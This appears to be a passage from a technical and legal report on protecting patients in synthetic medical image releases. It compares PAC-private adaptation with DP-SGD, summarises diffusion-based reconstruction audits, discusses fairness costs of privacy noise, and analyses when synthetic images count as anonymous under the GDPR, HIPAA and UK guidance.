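### PAC-private adaptation

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models*, argue that DP is stricter than necessary when the aim is only to stop people from rebuilding private photographs. They propose a weaker promise, reconstruction privacy. Let p_0 be the best chance of producing a close match to some private photograph for an adversary who knows only what such photographs generally look like. Let p_1 be the best chance once the adversary has also seen the released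 adapter, meaning a LoRA file or a Textual Inversion vector. The promise is that

p_1 · ln(p_1/p_0) + (1 − p_1) · ln((1 − p_1)/(1 − p_0)) ≤ β

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probabilities, and β is the budget. This divergence cannot exceed the mutual information between the private photographs and the adapter, so limiting the mutual information to β is enough to satisfy the inequality. This result comes from the PAC privacy framework.

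Miao and colleagues limit the mutual information as follows:

1. Draw a random sample, with replacement, from the private photographs and train an adapter on it. Repeat this 96 times.
2. Measure how much the 96 adapters vary. Call the variance along each independent direction λ_i.
3. Train the final adapter on the private photographs and add Gaussian noise to it once, with variance e_i = √λ_i · Σ_j √λ_j / (2β) along direction i.

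This method adds noise once, mostly in the directions where the adapter varies most, whereas DP-SGD adds it at every training step. Images generated from the noisy adapter reveal no more than the adapter does. The table shows the results at budgets matched to epsilons of 3 and 10.

| Private images | Measure | DP-SGD, 3 | PAC-private, 3 | DP-SGD, 10 | PAC-private, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 4 to 6 photographs each | Similarity to the real object | 0.140 | 0.232 | 0.149 | 0.352 |
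| Faces, 12 photographs each | Similarity to the real face | 0.002 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.103 |
| Satellite images | Classifier accuracy | 33.1% | 33.4% | 35.5% | 39.6% |
| Blood cells, eight types | Classifier accuracy | 12.3% | 12.7% | 14.1% | 26.4% |

DP-SGD learned almost nothing from a handful of photographs, as DP requires when each photograph is a large share of the data. The PAC-private adapters learned much more. But at the tighter budget, neither method produced a useful blood-cell classifier when compared with the 12.5% accuracy expected from guessing.

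Miao and colleagues convert epsilon into β by matching the two guarantees at a single value of p_0, so the matched budgets give different protection at other values. For an epsilon of 3, the guarantees match at a p_0 of about 5%, where both let the adversary's chance rise to about 95%, and β is about 2.7. If p_0 is 1 in 1,000, DP limits p_1 to about 2%, while a β of 2.7 allows up to about 49%. Part of the gain in quality therefore comes from a weaker guarantee.

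Reconstruction privacy also does not rule out membership inference. If an attacker starts with a 50% chance of guessing membership correctly, the left side of the inequality cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, so a β of 2.7 does not restrict the guess at all. DP at an epsilon of 3 limits any attack to identifying about 2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Membership in a dataset of melanoma patients reveals the diagnosis, which reconstruction privacy can leave exposed. Its guarantee is also an average over the datasets that might have been collected, whereas DP protects even the most unusual patient in the worst dataset.

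The proof also assumes that the developer knows exactly how adapters vary, but the procedure estimates this from 96 runs. Ninety-six adapters can vary in at most 95 independent directions, and a Textual Inversion vector has 768 numbers, so the published algorithm adds no noise in at least 673 directions. If the final adapter differs from the others in any of those directions, the proof does not cover it.

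In the face experiment, all 96 samples came from the same 12 photographs of one person. The adapters therefore varied with the photographs in each sample, not with the person's identity, so the noise hides which photographs were used rather than who the person was. Miao and colleagues count a closer likeness as a success because they want personalised pictures, but a hospital would count it as a leak.

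### What a strong attacker can rebuild at a given budget

A hospital cannot tell from epsilon what its patients' photographs would look like if an attacker reconstructed them. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) tests this for DP-SGD with an adversary who can alter the model during training and see each noisy gradient. The adversary puts a suitable layer at the front of the network so that the gradient contains the training image. DP-SGD then clips the gradient and adds noise, which leaves the adversary with a dimmed, noisy copy of the image.

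A noisy copy of an image is exactly what a diffusion model can clean up. The adversary estimates the amount of noise, finds the matching noise level in a public diffusion model and runs the sampler from there. Schwethelm and colleagues tried this on 5,000 test images from each of three collections. They report the results by μ, which is the length of the clipped signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise:

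- Above a μ of about 20, the rebuilt pictures resembled the originals.
- Between about 20 and 5, they drifted away from the originals but often kept the general type of picture, its colours or the person's gender.
- At 5 and below, they were no closer to the original than one random test image is to another.

The adversary's prior mattered, as it did in the reconstruction attacks described earlier. A model trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs reconstructed faces and chest X-rays less well than models trained on those kinds of image, and it needed a weaker privacy setting to succeed. An adversary without the original can also tell which details to trust. Schwethelm and colleagues generated five reconstructions from each noisy image and found that their similarity to one another was a good predictor of their similarity to the original. In one example, the reconstructions agreed on hair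 colour down to a μ of 20 and on gender down to a μ of 5.

Existing theory did not predict these results. A bound that assumes the adversary has 256 candidates that include the target greatly overstated the danger, while one that assumes no prior knowledge of images understated it. The researchers suggest that data owners run the attack on their own images and look at the resulting pictures, which non-specialists can judge more easily than an epsilon. They stress that this communicates risk but provides no guarantee.

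Few adversaries could do all of this. In the 2024 version of the paper, Schwethelm and colleagues note that simple countermeasures often prevent an adversary from altering the model, even in federated learning. Someone who receives only the generated images has no access to the gradients.

For a single noisy gradient and a delta of 0.00001, a μ of 5 corresponds to an epsilon of about 33, a budget most specialists would call very weak. Reconstruction thus fails long before DP becomes strict, but membership inference still works at this budget because an adversary who already has the photograph only needs to check whether the noisy copy points in the same direction. At a μ of 5, the best possible test would identify about 97% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Pictures that look unlike the originals are therefore no assurance that membership is private.

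The same scale roughly indicates how exposed the starting point of image-to-image generation is. With Stable Diffusion's schedule and a compressed photograph of typical length, μ is about 80 at strength 0.5, 31 at 0.75 and 9 at 1.0. An adversary who obtained the noised starting point could probably rebuild a close likeness at strengths 0.5 and 0.75, but only general features at 1.0. These values overstate what a recipient of the published image could do, because that image is further removed from the photograph than the starting point is. They are also approximate because the experiments added noise to pixels, not to compressed images.

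### Who pays for the noise

Clipping and noise affect rare groups most. DP-SGD clips every gradient to the same maximum length, and unusual photographs tend to produce long gradients, so clipping shortens theirs most. The noise added afterwards is the same size whether the model is learning a pattern from 5,000 photographs or from 50. In Private Evolution, a rare disease receives few votes, so the noise is large relative to its count. In the averaging example, the dermatofibromas disappeared while the common moles barely changed.

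Chung and colleagues' skin-cancer results, described earlier, fit this pattern. DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for patients with the darkest skin than for patients with a lighter, more common skin type. Without privacy noise, the classifier was more accurate on the darkest skin (75.7%) than on the lighter skin (71.2%), so it remained slightly more accurate there even after the larger loss. The dataset has only 924 images, and a minority of them show the darkest skin type, so a few patients could change these figures.

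The synthetic data methods in the same benchmark reduced performance on the darkest skin type much less on average. Most of them have no formal guarantee, so this average doesn't show whether images from a DP-trained generator would also limit the loss. A hospital that chooses a DP method should measure accuracy for each skin type and each diagnosis before release, because overall accuracy could stay high even if the classifier stopped recognising a rare cancer. This test also uses real patients' photographs, so publishing its exact results would require part of the privacy budget.

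## When shared synthetic images count as anonymous in law

Hospitals often choose synthetic images because truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, so anyone may copy it, republish it or train software on it without needing a legal basis under that law. If the images still count as personal data, they are health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other kinds. The hospital would then need a specific legal ground to share them and could hardly publish them openly without the patients' explicit consent.

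The GDPR has no separate category for synthetic data, so an image's artificial origin does not settle whether it is anonymous. The law also applies while the hospital is generating the images, because that step uses patients' photographs. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, makes this clear in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The hospital needs a legal basis for generating the images and must tell patients about it, even if the resulting images are anonymous.

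### Who could identify a patient, and how easily

The basic test for anonymity is in Recital 26, one of the explanatory statements that open the GDPR. As quoted in PANELFIT's *Definition of Anonymous*, it treats data as anonymous if the data does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the organisation responsible for the data or by anyone else, taking into account cost, time and available technology.

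The Court of Justice of the EU explained how to apply the test in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (September 2025), known as EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without names, and people complained that the SRB had not told them. The court held that such data is not always personal for every holder, because a recipient may have no way to identify anyone. The SRB still had to tell people where their comments might go, because it could identify them when it collected the comments. The case arose under a sister law to the GDPR that has essentially the same definition of personal data.

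By this reasoning, a hospital's synthetic images might be anonymous data for a research institute but personal data for the hospital, which keeps the originals. However, the Court's full judgment, reproduced by Lexploria, adds that if the institute passes the images on, and it cannot be ruled out that the next recipient has reasonable means of identifying patients, the images are personal data for that transfer and for that recipient.

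Publishing the images on the open web makes everyone a recipient, including relatives and insurers who may have other photographs of the patient. The EDPB also advises against assuming that nobody will want to identify anyone, since motives change and are hard to prove. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical safeguards but does not count as a legal prohibition.

The definition of personal data may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that information should not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person. Under the proposed text, quoted by Stalla-Bourdillon in *Deja vu in data protection*, a later recipient's ability to identify the person would not by itself make the information personal for that organisation. If this is adopted, the institute could worry less about who receives the pictures next.

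The member states rejected the change. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (October 2026) reports that their agreed position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymised data, which is stripped of names but still traceable with extra information. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position. On 17 November, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a German news page that tracks the proposal, still listed the GDPR changes as planned, so the existing definition remained in force.

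### Three questions and the attacks that answer them

The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, set out three risks in its Opinion 05/2014. Bloomberg Law's *The EU Article 29 Working Party’s Opinion on Privacy and Anonymity* summarises them as singling out a person's record, linking records about the same person, and inferring facts about someone from the rest of the data. The EDPB's draft of July 2026 turns these risks into criteria. Data counts as anonymous if it meets all three, and may still be anonymous if it fails one, but only if further analysis shows that the failure does not make anyone identifiable.

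| Question from 2014 | Criterion in the 2026 draft | Attack that tests it on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone single out a person? | No unique combination of attributes relates to one person | Reconstruction of the source image |
| Can someone link records about a person? | No match with information about the same person held elsewhere | Origin matching, face matching |
| Can someone infer facts about a person? | No conclusion about one person that depends on that person's data | Membership and attribute inference |

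The match between questions and attacks is approximate, since one attack can answer several questions.

A person can be singled out without being named. The EDPB treats a person as identified if others can distinguish them and treat them differently, and gives the example of the only person in a street who is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog. A tattoo beside a melanoma could identify a patient in the same way. But almost every photograph is a unique combination of pixels, including a synthetic one that shows no real person. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the features that make an image unique came from a real patient, which a reconstruction attack tests.

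Linking is a concern because patients have other photographs of their skin on their phones and in old insurance claims. Adding noise may not prevent a match. The EDPB warns that noisy data can leak in unexpected ways and that it is hard to tell how much inaccuracy is enough.

For inference, the EDPB separates lessons about people in general (class-level information) from facts about one person (instance-level information). A classifier may learn from the synthetic images that a certain pattern usually means melanoma, and a doctor may apply this to a new patient. That does not make the images personal data, because the conclusion did not depend on the new patient's records.

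The EDPB also proposes a test for whether a release relates to a person when nobody can trace how a conclusion was reached. The data owner produces the release twice, once with the person's records and once without them. If the conclusion follows only from the version that includes those records, the release relates to that person. Membership tests with shadow models make essentially this comparison, and differential privacy limits how much the two versions can differ. A hospital that has run membership tests therefore already has evidence directly relevant to the legal question.

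The comparison also helps with phantom matches, which are synthetic faces that resemble someone whose images the generator never used. Leaving that person out would change nothing, so the resemblance would not make the face that person's data. The test does not address the harm a stranger could still cause by mistaking the face for a real person's.

### Two releases from one hospital

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a public generator on its 8,012 lesion photographs and prepares two datasets for open publication. For the first, it captions each photograph and generates images from the captions. For the second, it makes ten variants of each photograph by starting the generator from that photograph at strength 0.5.

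The EDPB classes synthetic data, like AI models, as data that represents correlations in the original information and not the information itself. This fits the caption images reasonably well, because each one draws on patterns learned from many patients, but it does not fit the variants, each of which starts from one patient's photograph. The variants are closer to altered patient records, and the EDPB considers detailed records of individuals the easiest kind of data to re-identify.

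The ten variants may also have to be judged together. The EDPB defines a record as everything in the dataset known to relate to the same person, and says that several photographs of one face can form a single record. If file names or shared details reveal which variants belong together, an adversary can combine them, as the averaged CemiFace pictures showed.

| Question | Images from captions | Ten variants of each photograph |
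|---|---|---|
| Singling out | A risk if a caption mentions a tattoo or a hospital number, or if the weights return a stored photograph | A serious risk if the tattoo or handwriting survives |
| Linking | Unlikely for most patients, unless the generator memorised their photographs | Likely to succeed for an adversary who has the source photograph, and possible with other photographs of the same lesion |
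| Inferring | Depends mainly on how much the weights leak | A confident match also reveals membership, and with it the diagnosis |

On this reading, the openly published variants would probably not be anonymous. No study has tested this attack on variants of patients' photographs, but at strength 0.5 a variant could retain far more information about its source photograph than a match requires. The hospital would do better to raise the strength or use source photographs of people who agreed to publication, and then repeat the test.

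The images generated from captions are more likely to count as anonymous, but the text prompts alone do not make them so. In the benchmark by Chung and colleagues, skin-cancer images generated from disease names still exposed some members of the training set through the weights. Those generators were trained on far fewer photographs than this hospital has, so its images may leak less.

In the EDPB's view, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If even a few patients are exposed, the hospital must therefore treat the entire set as personal data unless it handles the exposed part separately. In the dermatofibroma example, the hospital might need to withhold images of 92 lesions to publish images of the other 7,920.

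Controlled sharing could change whether the variants count as anonymous. The draft guidelines describe a research institute that keeps a medical table behind strong security and concludes that nobody who knows the patients is likely to obtain it. Matching a record to a patient requires outside knowledge of that patient, so the institute can rule out that attack. The same reasoning could apply to lesion images on a secure server, as long as the institute works for its own purposes. If it analyses the images on the hospital's behalf, they count as personal data for the institute too, because the hospital can identify the patients.

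### If the hospital also releases a model

A hospital that publishes its generator or a classifier has to assess the model as well. For the model to count as anonymous, the EDPB (2024) requires in its Opinion 28/2024 that the likelihood of extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries both be insignificant, considering all means reasonably likely to be used. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* lists membership inference and inversion among the attacks to consider.

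This test also applies to each person separately. Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025) gives the example of a public figure whose data is easier to extract than other people's, which could mean that the entire model is not anonymous. Ann Graham Lotz was such a case, since Stable Diffusion returned her portrait even though extraction failed for almost all captions. A hospital cannot rely on a low average extraction rate if a few of its patients are as exposed as she was.

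### Rules in the United States and the United Kingdom

American law gives hospitals a more concrete test. Under HIPAA's Privacy Rule, health data stops being protected once a hospital has de-identified it, which it can do in two ways. The simpler one, called Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 types of identifier, including medical record numbers, biometric identifiers, full-face photographs "and any comparable images", and any other unique identifying characteristic. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient.

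HIPAA's Safe Harbor list would require removing the number on the ruler from the forearm photograph, and probably the tattoo too. Faces are harder, because the list was written before diffusion models could generate a new face from a patient's portrait. Such a face is not a photograph of the patient, but it may be a "comparable image" if face-recognition software still matches it to the portrait.

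Safe Harbor does not require a hospital to run any attack, and its list of identifiers does not include membership in a dataset. A hospital could therefore meet it with lesion images that reveal who was in the training set. Hospitals also have a reason not to audit their images, because finding a match may give them the actual knowledge that rules out Safe Harbor.

The alternative, Expert Determination, suits synthetic images better. A qualified expert must conclude, and document, that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small". The expert can use the results of matching and membership tests as evidence. The US Department of Health and Human Services has declined to set a universal numerical threshold for "very small".

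The UK kept the GDPR's test for anonymity after leaving the EU. In its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, considers synthetic data anonymous only if nobody can infer from it the personal data it was modelled on. The guidance mentions the risk to outliers and suggests differential privacy to protect them, though this makes the data less useful. It does not separately address images conditioned on a single person's photograph.

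### How small a risk is small enough

Neither the Court nor the EDPB has set a numerical threshold for "insignificant" risk. According to the EDPB, the risk need not be zero, and an attack counts as effective if its results are accurate and certain enough for someone to distinguish a person and treat them differently. It can be effective even if it works against only one person in a large dataset.

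In one of the EDPB's examples, an attacker estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation but gets only one right, and cannot tell which. The EDPB does not consider this attack effective, because the attacker would still be guessing about each employee. This reasoning favours measures of confident identification, such as the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, over average scores such as AUC.

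However, confidence depends on what the adversary knew beforehand. In the earlier insurer example, only 56% of the accusations were right when few of the candidates were in the dataset. An insurer could well treat someone differently, by charging them more, because of a 56% chance that they have had melanoma. It is unclear whether a regulator would call that confidence "sufficiently high". Wrongly accused customers would face the same treatment, but the dataset would not count as their personal data because it contains nothing about them.

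Differential privacy lets a hospital state the worst case. If delta is negligible, Bayes' rule implies that an attack can multiply the odds that someone is in the dataset by at most e^epsilon. The table assumes that the person had a 1% chance of being in the dataset before the attack.

| Epsilon | Highest possible confidence after the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

For this adversary, the risk at an epsilon of 1 would be easy to defend as insignificant, while a guarantee with an epsilon of 10 would prove very little. No rule sets a cutoff between the two. The limit on the adversary's chance of being right also rises if they start with better information. If that chance is already 50%, an epsilon of 1 allows it to rise to as much as 73%.

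Synthetic images that count as anonymous when published can also become personal data later. The EDPB regards data as personal again once the risk of re-identification is no longer insignificant, and it expects AI agents to make re-identification easier. It therefore recommends periodic reassessment. A hospital can act on a reassessment if it shares its images through a server it controls, but it cannot retrieve a dataset that thousands of people have already downloaded.
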